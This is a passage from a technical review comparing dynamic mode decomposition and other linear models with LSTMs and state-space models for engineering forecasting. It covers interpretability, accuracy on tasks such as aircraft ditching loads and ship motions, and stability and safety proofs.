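If the copy and the LSTM give different answers, an explanation based on the copy does not explain the LSTM's answer. This matters most on board an aircraft, because the authority would have evidence about the copy, but the aircraft would fly with the LSTM. Even if the two agree in 99% of cases, the remaining 1% could be the unusual ones that matter for safety.

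One solution is to use the copy instead of the network, if it is accurate enough. Another is to find the largest possible gap between their outputs. If the copy's output never exceeds 5 and the gap never exceeds 0.5, the LSTM's output never exceeds 5.5. But proving that limit for every input requires proving something about the LSTM itself, which the copy was supposed to avoid.

An explanation can also seem convincing without describing the network correctly. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) applied DMD to the hidden states of three language models that classify texts. These models produce a hidden state for each successive word, so the states form a time series even though the models are not recurrent. The paper used the five strongest modes to rank the words by their influence on the classification, and its rankings scored better than those of several standard methods.

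The score measured how closely the explanations matched rankings by another language model, GPT-4.1, which ordered words by importance given the text and its label. Two human annotators agreed with GPT-4.1 almost as well as with each other. But if a model had learned to classify product reviews by an irrelevant word, a correct explanation would rank that word first and score lower for it. The experiment therefore shows that the explanations are plausible, but not whether they reflect how the models work.

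### Recurrent networks with linear cells

Designing a network to be readable may be easier than interpreting it afterwards. In *The Power of Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), Stolzenburg, Michael and Obst remove the nonlinear functions from the cells. If W is the matrix of weights and x₀ the starting state, the state after t steps is Wᵗx₀. When W has a full set of eigenvectors, this splits into a sum of modes, like a DMD forecast. The network can also contain hidden cells, in addition to the measured quantities. These cells act as extra memory, much like time delays in DMD.

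Training is also simple. Stolzenburg and colleagues give the hidden cells fixed random weights and find the output weights by solving linear equations. They then split the network into its components and remove those that contribute least. In one test, they started with 30 hidden cells and samples from part of a sine wave. The method reduced the network to two cells, the minimum, in every trial. For part of a parabola, it reached the minimum of three cells in about 65% of trials.

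The parabola shows that even these eigenvalues need care. To produce t², a network can store t², t and 1 in its three cells and update them as follows:

t² → t² + 2t + 1,  t → t + 1,  1 → 1

The output grows without limit even though all three eigenvalues are 1, which normally means that nothing grows or fades. The matrix has only one independent eigenvector, so the output is not a sum of modes. An engineer has to check for this case before interpreting the eigenvalues.

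A network with linear cells cannot apply a nonlinear function to its inputs. For example, it could not calculate air resistance that rises with the square of a measured speed. It can still reproduce any recorded series, including a nonlinear one such as t².

### Piecewise-linear networks

A less restrictive choice is a network that follows different linear rules in different regions. Hess, Götz and Durstewitz (2026), in *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, use networks of the form

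zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W max(0, V zₜ₋₁ + b) + h

where z is the hidden state, b and h are lists of constants, and the function max(0, ·) replaces every negative number with zero. Each number in V zₜ₋₁ + b is therefore either switched on or switched off. As long as the pattern of switches stays the same, the network follows a single linear rule plus a constant. Unlike the linearisation of an LSTM, this rule is exact throughout the region.

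An engineer can use this to calculate resting points and cycles. Consider a network with one hidden number:

zₜ = 0.5 zₜ₋₁ + 1 − 2 max(0, zₜ₋₁)

For negative z, the rule is 0.5z + 1. Its fixed point would be 2, which is not negative, so the network has no fixed point in that region. For positive z, the rule is 1 − 1.5z, which has a fixed point at 0.4. The slope there is −1.5, so the network moves away from this point, jumping from one side of it to the other.

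To look for a two-step cycle, suppose the state alternates between a positive number p and a negative number n. Then n = 1 − 1.5p and p = 1 + 0.5n. The solution is p = 0.857 and n = −0.286, which have the right signs. Over one full cycle, a small deviation is multiplied by −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75, so it shrinks by a quarter and the cycle is stable. This short calculation shows how the network behaves in the long run, even though it is nonlinear and recurrent.

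The drawback is that a network with 50 switches can have up to 2⁵⁰ regions, or about a million billion, and a cycle can pass through several of them. A search can't try them all, so it may miss some fixed points or cycles.

### Latent diffeomorphic DMD

The hybrid by Diepeveen and colleagues, latent diffeomorphic DMD, tries to combine the readable memory of DMD with the accuracy of an RNN. For predicting the flow of a river, the model is

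vₜ = g(φ⁻¹(Kᵗq₀ − f(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the weather on day t and vₜ is the flow. The functions f, g and φ are neural networks, and φ is a diffeomorphism, a smooth function with a smooth inverse. The matrix K consists of the rotating blocks described earlier, and q₀ is the starting position. To keep training stable, Diepeveen and colleagues set all the decay rates to zero.

The memory Kᵗq₀ is easy to read because it consists of oscillations at fixed frequencies. A person can list the frequencies and calculate the phase of each oscillation on any day. But this memory depends only on the date, whereas an LSTM can store what the weather was like last week. Just after heavy rain ends, the hybrid can account for it only through the current day's inputs, which include soil moisture and snow depth. The neural networks that combine the oscillations with the weather are as hard to read as any others.

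Diepeveen and colleagues compared the model with an LSTM on artificial data and on records from Muddy Creek in Utah. In the scores below, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

| Data | Latent diffeomorphic DMD | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, training period | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Artificial, later period | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Muddy Creek, training period | 0.75 | 0.89 |
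| Muddy Creek, later period | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The hybrid had an advantage on the artificial data, which came from equations of the same form. On the real river, it was much less accurate than the LSTM, and its score fell sharply outside the training period. Diepeveen and colleagues suspect that the LSTM is better at removing noise. Another reason may be that the clocks can't store past weather.

The frequencies are also less informative than they seem, because Diepeveen and colleagues set them before training to the strongest frequencies in the river-flow record. An engineer could find those frequencies with standard signal analysis, without any model.

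### State-space models

State-space sequence models, which researchers use for language and other long sequences, show that a linear memory does not guarantee an interpretable model. In a simple version, each layer updates its hidden state with a linear rule, zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + U xₜ. A computer can process many steps of this rule in parallel, so with enough processors, the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

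A full model stacks many such layers and applies nonlinear functions between them. An eigenvalue in the tenth layer describes how long that layer retains a signal, but the signal has already passed through nine nonlinear steps and has no obvious meaning. The number of eigenvalues is also a problem, since a model with 48 layers, each with 1,000 channels of 16 hidden numbers, would have 768,000.

Some of these models, such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, also let the input change the rule:

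zₜ = A(xₜ) zₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ) xₜ

Suppose a number in the hidden state is multiplied by 0.1 when the input is a full stop and by 0.99 at every other step. It then retains information within a sentence and loses most of it at the end. This is useful, but the number has no single rate of decay. The update is linear in the hidden state once the inputs are known, yet doubling the inputs does not double the result. The update to an LSTM's cell state is also linear once the gates and the candidate are known.

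Even a model with one layer and a fixed matrix can stop being linear when it forecasts. Hess and colleagues show this for models that use a nonlinear function to turn the hidden state into a prediction. During training, the model receives the measured value at every step, so its hidden state follows a linear rule. When it forecasts, it receives its own previous prediction instead, so the nonlinear function becomes part of the rule that updates the hidden state. The resulting model is mathematically the same as the piecewise-linear network above, apart from a limit on the rank of one matrix.

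The one-number example can arise from a recurrent model whose hidden state follows zₜ = 0.5 zₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₁ + 1 and which predicts −2 max(0, zₜ) for xₜ. An engineer who saw the coefficient 0.5 would expect disturbances to halve at each step and the model to settle down. But when the model runs on its own predictions, its hidden state follows the earlier rule and ends up alternating between 0.857 and −0.286.

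### Why "linear or recurrent" is a false choice

DMD is itself recurrent, because it carries a state from each step to the next, and it amounts to an RNN with linear cells whose hidden state is the measurement. In *Gradient-Free Training of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bolager, Cukarska and colleagues (2024) build a nonlinear RNN by choosing the weights of a hidden layer at random and calculating the rest with extended DMD. The result is both an RNN and a Koopman model. At every step it maps back to the original state variables and applies the nonlinear layer again, so powers of the Koopman matrix's eigenvalues need not describe forecasts of more than one step.

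| Model | Rule when it forecasts | What the eigenvalues describe |
|---|---|---|
| DMD | Linear | The whole forecast |
| RNN with linear cells | Linear | The whole forecast |
| Piecewise-linear RNN | Linear within each region | The forecast while it stays in one region |
| LSTM | Nonlinear | Small deviations from a fixed point |
| Latent diffeomorphic DMD | Linear memory, nonlinear output | The frequencies of the memory |
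| State-space model with nonlinear output | Nonlinear when it runs on its own predictions | The memory while it receives measured data |

A model's interpretability depends most on whether it still follows a known linear rule when it runs on its own output. As with Koopman autoencoders, it also helps if fixed weights turn the hidden state back into measurements. Inputs should add to the state without changing the rule, or each input sequence will have its own set of eigenvalues. The model also needs to be small enough for someone to examine its parts. By these standards, a recurrent network with four linear cells is easier to understand than an extended DMD model with a million matrix entries.

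## How much accuracy is lost by choosing a linear model?

Choosing a linear model sometimes loses no accuracy and sometimes makes the forecast useless. In published comparisons, the linear model's error ranges from less than that of an LSTM to about twice that of the best recurrent network. The result depends partly on how much data each model receives and how far ahead it has to forecast. But there is some behaviour that no linear rule can reproduce, however much data it gets.

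### Two resting points

Under the rule x → 1.5x − 0.5x³, a quantity that starts at 0.1 goes to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97, and then settles at 1. If it starts at −0.1, it settles at −1 in the same way. A thin metal strip that can buckle to the left or to the right behaves similarly.

A linear map cannot have two stable resting points. If a matrix A leaves the states p and q unchanged, it also leaves the state halfway between them unchanged, because A(p + q)/2 = (Ap + Aq)/2 = (p + q)/2. The same is true of every other point on the line through p and q. After a small push from p towards q, the system therefore stays where it was pushed instead of returning to p, so p is not stable. The same argument holds if a constant is added to the map.

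DMD still fits a multiplier to such a system. If the starting values in the data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the multiplier with the smallest squared error is 1.2, so the model predicts growth of 20% per step without limit. Starting from 0.1, it predicts 3.8 after 20 steps, when the true value is 1. The multiplier is close to 1.5 if all the data come from near 0, and close to 1 if they all come from near 1 and −1, in which case the model predicts almost no change per step.

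Lifting does not fully solve the problem if the added functions are continuous, meaning that nearby states get nearby values. Suppose that a finite list of continuous functions g(x) follows a linear rule exactly. Its values then approach g(1) from every start above 0, however small, and g(−1) from every start below 0. When all the forecasts of a finite linear model settle down, the final values depend continuously on the starting values, so they cannot jump as x passes through 0. This means that g(−1), g(0) and g(1) must all be equal, which makes the three resting points indistinguishable in the lifted model.

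*Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, no continuous lifting to a linear system can give every state its own description if the original system has several isolated resting points. Other researchers had already found two counterexamples to an earlier claim that no lifting at all could do this. One uses a discontinuous lifting of a system with three resting points, and the other is a smooth system that does not meet the theorem's conditions.

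For the rule above, the sign of x is a useful discontinuous function. It stays the same at every step, so it has the eigenvalue 1, and it identifies which resting point x will approach. But the modeller has to know that the boundary is at 0 to use it. Finding the boundary is easy for one number and much harder for the 16,384 loads on a ditching aircraft. An LSTM can learn such a boundary from data, and even the one-cell network in the previous section had two stable resting points.

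### Self-sustained oscillation and chaos

Some systems oscillate on their own at an amplitude that does not depend on how they started. Examples include the vortices behind a cylinder and the flutter of certain wings, which grows to a fixed amplitude and stays there.

In a simple model of this, the strength of an oscillation follows the rule above, and its phase advances by 30 degrees at each step. Every nonzero start then leads to a 12-step cycle of strength 1. A linear model with an eigenvalue of size 1 and an angle of 30 degrees can forecast the settled cycle perfectly. But it keeps whatever strength it starts with, so from 0.1 it would stay at 0.1 forever. If the engineer fits the model to the early growth instead, the eigenvalue has a size of about 1.5, and the model predicts a strength of over 300 after 20 steps from the same start. DMD can describe the growth or the settled cycle,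 but it needs a different matrix for each.

Chaotic systems are sensitive to tiny differences in their starting state, yet their motion stays within bounds. A standard example doubles a number at each step and drops the whole-number part, so 0.8 becomes 1.6 and then 0.6. Starting values of 0.1 and 0.101 become 0.6 and 0.856 after eight steps. In a linear model, the difference between two forecasts follows the same rule as the forecasts. If the model doubles every difference, it must also double a state of 0.001 at each step, so that state exceeds 1,000 after 20 steps. A linear model therefore can't be this sensitive and stay within bounds.

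An LSTM can do both, but it still can't forecast a chaotic system far ahead, because errors in the starting measurement also grow. If the sensor in the example is accurate to 0.001, any forecast is useless after about nine steps. Over longer periods, an LSTM can still produce the right kind of motion, whereas a stable linear model's predictions decay or repeat the same oscillations.

### Refitting before every forecast

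Engineers can avoid some of these limits by refitting the linear model to the latest measurements before each forecast. The model then only has to be accurate near the current state and for a short time.

*Data-Driven Reduced-Complexity Modeling of Fluid Flows* (Schmidt, Towne and colleagues, 2026) sets forecasting tasks for other researchers and gives results for DMD and an LSTM as a starting point. One task uses laboratory measurements of air passing over an open cavity at 0.6 times the speed of sound. The data contain two components of the velocity at 7,854 points, recorded 16,000 times a second. For each of 32 test sequences, the models receive 70 snapshots and forecast the next 30, which cover about 1.9 milliseconds.

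Schmidt and colleagues fitted a separate DMD model with 25 modes to the 70 snapshots of each sequence. They trained the LSTM, which had 128 cells, on 12,800 other snapshots, each compressed to the weights of 25 fixed patterns. They measured error as the squared error divided by the squared size of the true flow, so a forecast of zero everywhere scores 1.

DMD was slightly more accurate at the first step, but its error grew faster, and the LSTM had a lower mean error over the next 16 steps. The LSTM's error exceeded 1 by step 13, so its advantage after that has no practical value. Schmidt and colleagues had expected forecasts to get much worse after about 20 steps, because the main structures in the flow cross the field of view in about 21 steps.

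The DMD forecasts looked more realistic, with fine turbulent structure like the real flow's, while the LSTM's were much smoother. The smoothness came from compressing the flow to 25 patterns, and adding more patterns made the LSTM harder to train without improving its accuracy. Squared error also favours smooth forecasts. Leaving out an eddy of strength 1 adds 1 to the error, while putting it in the wrong place adds 2, because the forecast then has both a missing eddy and a false one. An engineer who wants to know what kind of eddies to expect might therefore prefer the DMD forecast despite its higher error.

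Diez, Gaggero and Serani (2024), in *Data-driven forecasting of ship motions in waves*, found a clearer advantage for neural networks. They used eight detailed simulations of a naval destroyer in waves 7 metres high that approached diagonally from behind. The waves arrived at close to the ship's natural rolling frequency, so it was in danger of capsizing. The models had to forecast the ship's six motions and its rudder angle over the next one or three waves, each lasting about 32 time steps.

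The DMD model included time delays and rates of change. Before every forecast, Diez and colleagues refitted it to the last one or three waves. The table gives error relative to each quantity's normal variation, so always predicting the average would score about 1. A feedforward network receives the whole recorded window at once and has no hidden state. A bidirectional LSTM processes the window forwards and backwards.

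| Model | Error over one wave | Error over three waves |
|---|---|---|
| DMD with delays and rates of change | 0.288 | 0.652 |
| Feedforward network | 0.198 | 0.383 |
| LSTM | 0.180 | 0.394 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.144 | 0.346 |

DMD's error was about twice that of the bidirectional LSTM at both horizons, and its accuracy varied more between forecasts. The feedforward network did about as well as the ordinary LSTM, so recurrence does not explain DMD's larger error.

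The networks may have been more accurate because they are nonlinear, but they also had more data. Most of the simulations were available for training them, whereas each DMD model used only the last few waves. A linear model trained on the same simulations would have separated the two effects, but Diez and colleagues did not test one. They also chose the best settings for each method using its results on the test data, so all the errors in the table are somewhat too low.

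Unlike the networks, DMD needed no training. This advantage matters mainly when there are few past recordings, because training the networks took at most ten minutes on a laptop, and all the models then produced a forecast in about a second or less.

Refitting also makes DMD harder to interpret. In the cavity test, each of the 32 forecasts came from a different model, and the models had 800 modes in total. An engineer can examine the modes behind any one forecast, but has no single list of frequencies and decay rates to study in advance.

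### One linear model for many conditions

In another task, Schmidt and colleagues used a single linear model for a range of conditions. They simulated the slow, smooth flow around a flat plate that tilts up and down by 5 degrees around a base angle. The training data covered base angles of 25 and 30 degrees and several tilting frequencies. The models then forecast 130 steps for these conditions and for 15 new ones. The linear model was DMD with control, which took the plate's angle and its rate of change as inputs.

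For the training conditions, DMD had a slightly lower average error than the LSTM. DMD's error levelled off after about 80 steps, while the LSTM's continued to grow. For the new conditions, the LSTM was more accurate on average. Most of DMD's disadvantage came from four cases with tilting frequencies of 0.23 and 0.27, close to 0.24, the frequency at which the flow sheds vortices on its own. In the example Schmidt and colleagues show, DMD forecast the timing of the oscillations correctly but made them much too strong. The LSTM wrongly forecast that the oscillations would fade away, but its error was smaller.

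At a base angle of 25 degrees, the flow around a still plate becomes steady, whereas above 27 degrees it sheds vortices without any push. A linear model has to represent both behaviors with a single matrix. It also responds strongly to any push near one of its own frequencies, whereas in the real flow the vortices synchronize with the plate's motion, which is a nonlinear effect. This mismatch probably explains why DMD failed at those frequencies.

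*Data-driven aero-elastic modeling of flexible blended-wing-body aircraft* (Zeinalzadeh, 2025) compared DMD with control and an LSTM on a simulated flexible wing at changing airspeeds. The LSTM was much more accurate near the flutter speed. Its error was below 2% at airspeeds within the training range but increased outside it.

This may be because the linear model xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ uses the same matrix A at every airspeed. Flutter is dangerous because a vibration that shrinks at one airspeed can grow at a higher one. Suppose that it shrinks by 2% per step at the lower airspeed and grows by 1% at the higher one. Including airspeed in the inputs u can add a force on the wing, but it can't change the multiplier in A from 0.98 to 1.01.

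### Letting the matrix change with the conditions

In *Physics-Guided Spectral Parametric Reduced-Order Modeling for Transient Prediction of Controlled Dynamical Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow the matrix to change between conditions. They fit a separate DMD model with control for each of several conditions. They then work out how the eigenvalues, modes and input effects change across these conditions, and use this to build a model for a condition for which they have no data.

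Zhang and colleagues' main example is a simulated power plant in which a nuclear reactor heats a mixture of helium and xenon that drives a turbine. The conditions differ in the cycle's lowest temperature. At 390 and 400 kelvin, both outside the training range, the total error stayed below 1%. At 400 kelvin, every variable stayed within 3% of its true value throughout. They also trained and tuned an LSTM, which was less accurate, especially outside the training range and under new power demands.

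Zhang and colleagues used physical knowledge to prepare the linear model. They first subtracted the plant's steady values, so that the model had to describe only deviations from them. They also gave it the output of the controller that regulates the cooling. Without this input, the model still followed the main trend but matched the simulation less closely. The comparison therefore shows that a well-prepared linear model can beat an LSTM, but not how much of the advantage came from linearity itself.

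Another of their examples, a motor that drives a load through gears, shows how physical knowledge can help with extrapolation. For a given torque, acceleration is proportional to 1/J, where J is the inertia. Suppose acceleration is 10 when J = 0.1 and 5 when J = 0.2. A straight line through these points predicts −10 at J = 0.5, but the correct value is 2. A straight line fitted to acceleration against 1/J is exact. Zhang and colleagues made this change of variable and kept the error within 1%, even well outside the training range.

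For the power plant, the models with only two patterns were the easiest to read and also the most accurate, and they extrapolated most reliably. Models with three or more patterns also fitted noise, and their errors became hard to control.

This approach is more difficult when conditions change during a forecast. Zhang and colleagues also simulated vortices behind a cylinder while the speed of the incoming flow changed. Faster flow sheds vortices more often, but an eigenvalue has a fixed angle and therefore a fixed frequency, so DMD with control became less accurate. They solved this by measuring time in units that shrink as the flow speeds up, so that every cycle lasts the same number of units. The model then predicted the main vortex patterns correctly, even in extrapolation, but lost some local detail.

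### Ditching loads: the DMD test

The ditching study by Schwarz and colleagues (*AIAA Journal*, 2025) is especially relevant because its task comes from certification. While designing an aircraft, engineers may simulate several hundred landings on water to find the most critical ones. They then pass the loads from these landings to a structural analysis, which can take days. The researchers eventually want the loads to respond to the bending of the fuselage during the landing, which requires a very fast model.

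The data came from a simulation program called *ditch*, which divides the fuselage into slices and calculates the force on each slice from the momentum of the water it pushes aside. Schwarz and colleagues used 323 simulated landings for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The aircraft hit the water with a forward speed of about 67 to 87 metres per second and a sinking speed of 0.6 to 4 metres per second. In every landing, the nose was 6 degrees up and the water was calm. Most landings gave 18 to 35 snapshots, and the training set contained 8,510 in total.

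The networks had trouble with narrow pressure peaks, so Schwarz and colleagues first blurred the loads slightly. In one landing, this reduced the highest pressure from 2,370 to 810 kilopascals. They consider the blurring acceptable for predicting deformation, because the structure itself spreads the loads. They don't consider it necessarily acceptable for predicting where the structure would break. They also describe an extra network that can restore the sharp peaks.

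They fitted DMD to all 16,384 loads and kept 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 6,000 patterns. Each forecast started from the first snapshot after impact. With up to 2,000 patterns, DMD underestimated the peak loads at the very first step. With 6,000, the first step looked reasonable, but the second was clearly wrong. Each step also took 85 to 100 seconds, whereas *ditch*, the program DMD was supposed to replace, can simulate an entire landing in tens of seconds or a few minutes.

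### Was the test fair to DMD?

The DMD test was much smaller than the tests of the networks. Schwarz and colleagues show two forecast steps for one landing, without an error figure, and they didn't run DMD on the full set of 30 test landings.

DMD also had less information, since it started from one snapshot and the networks from three. A single snapshot shows where the loads are but not how they are changing. The best LSTM model gives some idea of how much this matters. Its average error was 0.027 with one snapshot, 0.020 with three and 0.010 with ten, so it still worked from one snapshot, but with about a third more error than from three.

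A linear model may depend more on past snapshots. For example, the aircraft spin models described earlier needed many time delays to predict accurately. Schwarz and colleagues did not try delays or give DMD the aircraft's speed as an input.

The DMD models probably fail mostly at predicting the next snapshot from the current one, either because one snapshot doesn't contain enough information or because the true rule isn't linear. Having too few patterns is probably not the main problem. Schwarz and colleagues found that 100 fixed patterns can reproduce the loads with an average error of 0.006, well below the forecasting error of any of their models, and even the smallest DMD model had five times as many patterns.

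The slow speed may be due more to the set-up than to DMD. Adding up 6,000 modes at 16,384 points takes about 98 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. Much of the reported time was probably spent finding the amplitudes of the 6,000 modes for the starting snapshot. An engineer could do most of this work once, before any forecast, or avoid it by compressing the loads first.

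A fairer test would compress each snapshot to 100 pattern weights and use the last three snapshots together. The resulting model would have a 300-by-300 matrix and could run in a fraction of a second. If it also failed on the 30 test landings, that would be much stronger evidence against a linear rule. The study shows that plain DMD from a single snapshot is unsuitable for this task, but it does not show how well the best linear model would do.

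### The Koopman autoencoder and the LSTM models

The Koopman autoencoder is a better comparison because it also received three snapshots. It compressed them to ten numbers and used a 10 × 10 matrix for each step. Its decoder had the same layers as that of the best LSTM model.

Training had to balance accuracy against linearity. One part of the training score penalised errors in the decoded loads, and another penalised hidden coordinates that did not follow the matrix. When the penalty for nonlinearity was too large, the encoder turned every landing into numbers close to zero, which follow any linear rule but contain almost no information. Schwarz and colleagues therefore gave this penalty a hundredth of the weight of the others and left it out at the start of training.

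They trained every model five times and compared the results on the 30 test landings. The table shows the typical error as a fraction of the highest load in the landing. Two of the LSTM models produce the loads directly, and one of these has extra layers that relate distant parts of the fuselage. The best model has a deep decoder that builds up the loads in several stages.

| Model | Weights | Average error | Landings with the lowest error |
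|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with deep decoder | 260,541 | 0.020 | 18 |
| LSTM with direct output and extra layers | 1,855,178 | 0.022 | 7 |
| LSTM with direct output | 1,844,938 | 0.024 | 4 |
| Koopman autoencoder | 216,751 | 0.025 | 1 |

The Koopman model's average error was 25% higher than the best LSTM's but only slightly higher than the simplest LSTM's. The choice of decoder therefore affected accuracy almost as much as the choice between the Koopman model and an LSTM. All four models took less than a tenth of a second per step.

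The average does not show some errors that could matter to a structural engineer. In one landing with a forward speed of 81 metres per second, the best Koopman model stayed within 2% of the peak load for the first 12 steps, but its error later rose to about 5%. It also missed loads towards the front of the aircraft. The best LSTM model stayed within 2% throughout.

Even the figure of 0.025 comes from a nonlinear version of the model, which decodes and re-encodes the loads after every step. When Schwarz and colleagues used only the matrix for the whole forecast and decoded the results afterwards, the model was consistently less accurate. They illustrate this with two landings but give no average error.

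The accuracy lost by making this model truly linear is therefore more than 25%, but how much more is unknown. Re-encoding probably helps because small errors in the hidden coordinates build up into combinations that no real landing produces, and decoding and re-encoding them moves them back towards combinations like those in the training data. The user has to choose between more accurate forecasts and eigenvalues that describe the whole forecast.

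All the test landings were also within the range of speeds used for training. The study therefore doesn't show which model would do better in conditions outside the training data, such as a faster landing or rough water. The linear model of the power plant had its greatest advantage over an LSTM when both were tested outside their training data.

### What the Hamburg group did next

In the ditching study, Schwarz and colleagues suggested that Koopman methods might improve interpretability. In their next paper, also from 2025, they instead kept the autoencoder and tried to make its ten hidden numbers readable by penalising correlations between them. In an ordinary autoencoder, several of these numbers tend to change together, so it is hard to say what any one of them does.

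With the penalty, the hidden numbers were almost uncorrelated. The researchers then changed one number at a time and looked at the decoded loads. The most active number was linked to the late phase of the impact, when the load forms a narrow crescent, and the next most active to the first contact and the early spread of the load. To check this, they set each number to zero for two snapshots of one landing. Without the "late" number, the model reproduced the tenth snapshot well but not the sixteenth, and without the "early" number the reverse was true.

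Making an autoencoder's latent variables uncorrelated seems to improve interpretability with little loss of accuracy. In *Conditional Neural Field based Reduced Order Model for Dynamic Ditching Load Prediction*, Schwarz and colleagues report an average error of about 0.022 for the uncorrelated autoencoder combined with an LSTM, compared with 0.020 for an ordinary autoencoder trained for the same time. The Koopman model had an error of 0.025 on the same landings. But the uncorrelated variables identify only which phase of the landing a snapshot belongs to. They have no fixed frequency or decay rate, and the LSTM that advances them in time is as hard to interpret as before.

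The 2026 paper is mainly about learning from simulations with different grids. The earlier models work only with loads on one fixed grid of points. The new model avoids this limit by using a network that takes a position on the fuselage and ten hidden numbers and returns the pressure there. With an LSTM for the changes over time, its average error was between 0.021 and 0.023, compared with 0.019 for an autoencoder with an LSTM. The smallest version had 88% fewer weights than the autoencoder but needed about two seconds to encode each snapshot.

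Neither follow-up paper tests DMD or a Koopman model on the ditching forecasts. The group chose to make the compressed description of the loads easier to read and kept an LSTM for the dynamics.

### Which systems suit each kind of model?

A linear model is a good choice for a system that stays near one operating point or has settled into a regular cycle. It is also useful when there are few recordings, since DMD could make its first cavity forecasts from 70 snapshots. If engineers know how operating conditions affect the system, they can build this knowledge into the linear model, which may then extrapolate better than an LSTM.

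An RNN is better suited than a single linear model to a system that moves between different kinds of behaviour, such as a wing that approaches and passes its flutter speed. It needs training recordings that cover these conditions, and its accuracy on the flexible wing fell once the airspeed left the training range. A set of linear models, one for each airspeed, would keep the eigenvalues readable. This approach would work less well if the airspeed changed quickly or if the vibration grew large enough to change its own damping.

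Before choosing a model, an engineer can test the system, or a detailed simulation of it, by doubling a disturbance. If the response also doubles at every step, a linear model can be accurate for disturbances of that size. Under the rule x → 1.5x − 0.5x³, starting values of 0.001 and 0.002 become 0.0076 and 0.0152 after five steps, so a linear model would work well. Starting values of 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.66 and 0.94, and a linear model would not work well there because the second result is much less than double the first.

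## Is a linear model easier to prove safe?

Proofs about a linear model are often short calculations, even when the model is too large for anyone to read. Some recurrent networks have short stability proofs too. But a proof about a model applies to a real system, such as an aircraft, only if there is also a known bound on the model's error, and linearity does not provide one.

### Stability and Lyapunov functions

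A linear model is stable, meaning that its forecast from any starting state eventually decays to zero, exactly when all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. The two-sensor model from earlier, with A = [[0.8, −0.4], [0.4, 0.8]], is stable because its eigenvalues have magnitude 0.894. A computer can find the eigenvalues of a matrix with a million entries in about a second.

A stable linear model can still reach a dangerous peak before it decays. The matrix [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.4]] has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4, so every state eventually decays to zero. But the state (0, 1) first becomes (2, 0.4), so the first quantity rises from 0 to 2 before it fades. If the structure breaks when that quantity reaches 1.5, checking only the eigenvalues would miss the failure.

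To bound the state at every step, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that they can show to shrink whatever the state is. For A, the sum of the squares works:

(0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂)² + (0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂)² = 0.8(x₁² + x₂²)

This sum is the squared distance from zero. It shrinks by 20% at each step, so the distance is multiplied by √0.8, or about 0.894. Every trajectory that starts within distance 1 of zero is therefore within (√0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.328 of zero after 10 steps.

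The plain sum of squares does not work for the other matrix, because the state first moves away from zero, but the weighted sum x₁² + 10x₂² works. Starting from (0, 1), it takes the values 10, 5.6, 3.5 and 1.5. Since it never exceeds 10, x₁ can never exceed √10, or about 3.2. The true peak is 2, so the bound is loose, but it holds for all time. Every stable linear model has a Lyapunov function of this kind, possibly with products such as x₁x₂ in it. A computer can find the weights by solving linear equations, whereas nonlinear models have no such general method.

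### Reachable sets

The reachable set after ten steps contains every state that the model can be in at that point. Ten steps of a linear model amount to a single multiplication by A¹⁰, which a computer can work out once and apply to all the starting states:

A¹⁰ = [[−0.025, 0.327], [−0.327, −0.025]]

If both sensors start anywhere between −1 and 1, neither reading can exceed 0.025 + 0.327 = 0.352 after ten steps. The start (−1, 1) reaches this bound, so it is exact. To show that a reading stays below a limit at every step, an engineer can repeat the calculation for A, A², A³ and so on, then use a Lyapunov function for the remaining steps.

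Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) applied this approach to very large systems in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*. An affine system follows a linear rule plus a constant. Their method saves time by calculating only the quantities that matter for the safety requirement and by using matrices whose entries are mostly zero. With enough structure of this kind, it can analyse a system with a billion state variables. A matrix that DMD fits to data usually has few zeros, but its reduced version is small enough to analyse without them.

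Even for a linear model, a proof can fail because of a poor choice of method. Suppose the engineer draws a new box around the reachable set after every step, instead of calculating A¹⁰ first. A rotates the square of starting states, and the upright box around the rotated square reaches 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 in each direction. The next step starts from this larger box, including corners that the model cannot reach. After ten steps the box extends to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, although the true limit is 0.352.

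Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, found the same effect in two trained state-space models that classify film reviews. The models' hidden states follow linear rules that rotate them. Xie and Alanwar tried to prove that changing each input number by up to a hundred-millionth could not alter the classification. With boxes, the bounds nearly always became too large for the computer to store when 1,024 or more words of unrelated text came before the review. They then used discs, which keep their shape when they turn, and could prove the result for 89% of reviews with one model and 93.5% with the other, in the limit of endlessly long preceding text.

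### A proof about the model or about the system

So far, each calculation for the two-sensor model has used only the matrix A. The real structure follows A only approximately, so its next state is A xₜ plus some error. Suppose the error is never larger than 0.05. If the distance from zero is at most r now, it is at most 0.894r + 0.05 at the next step. Starting from r = 1, the bound after ten steps is

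0.328 + 0.05 × (1 + 0.894 + 0.894² + … + 0.894⁹) = 0.646

This is almost twice the bound for the model alone. It also never falls below 0.05/(1 − 0.894), or about 0.47. The proof therefore no longer shows that the real vibration dies out, even though the model's forecasts decay to zero.

An error bound usually holds only in the region where someone has established it, such as within distance 1 of zero. With an error of 0.05, the bound on the state never rises above 1, so the state stays in that region and the proof holds. With an error of 0.11, the bound would be 1.004 after one step, so the state could leave the region and the proof would fail.

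Inspecting the matrix does not show whether the error is 0.05 or 0.5. In the earlier example, sensor noise caused DMD to model a growing wing vibration as a fading one. A proof that this model is stable would be correct, but the wing could still break because its actual vibration is growing.

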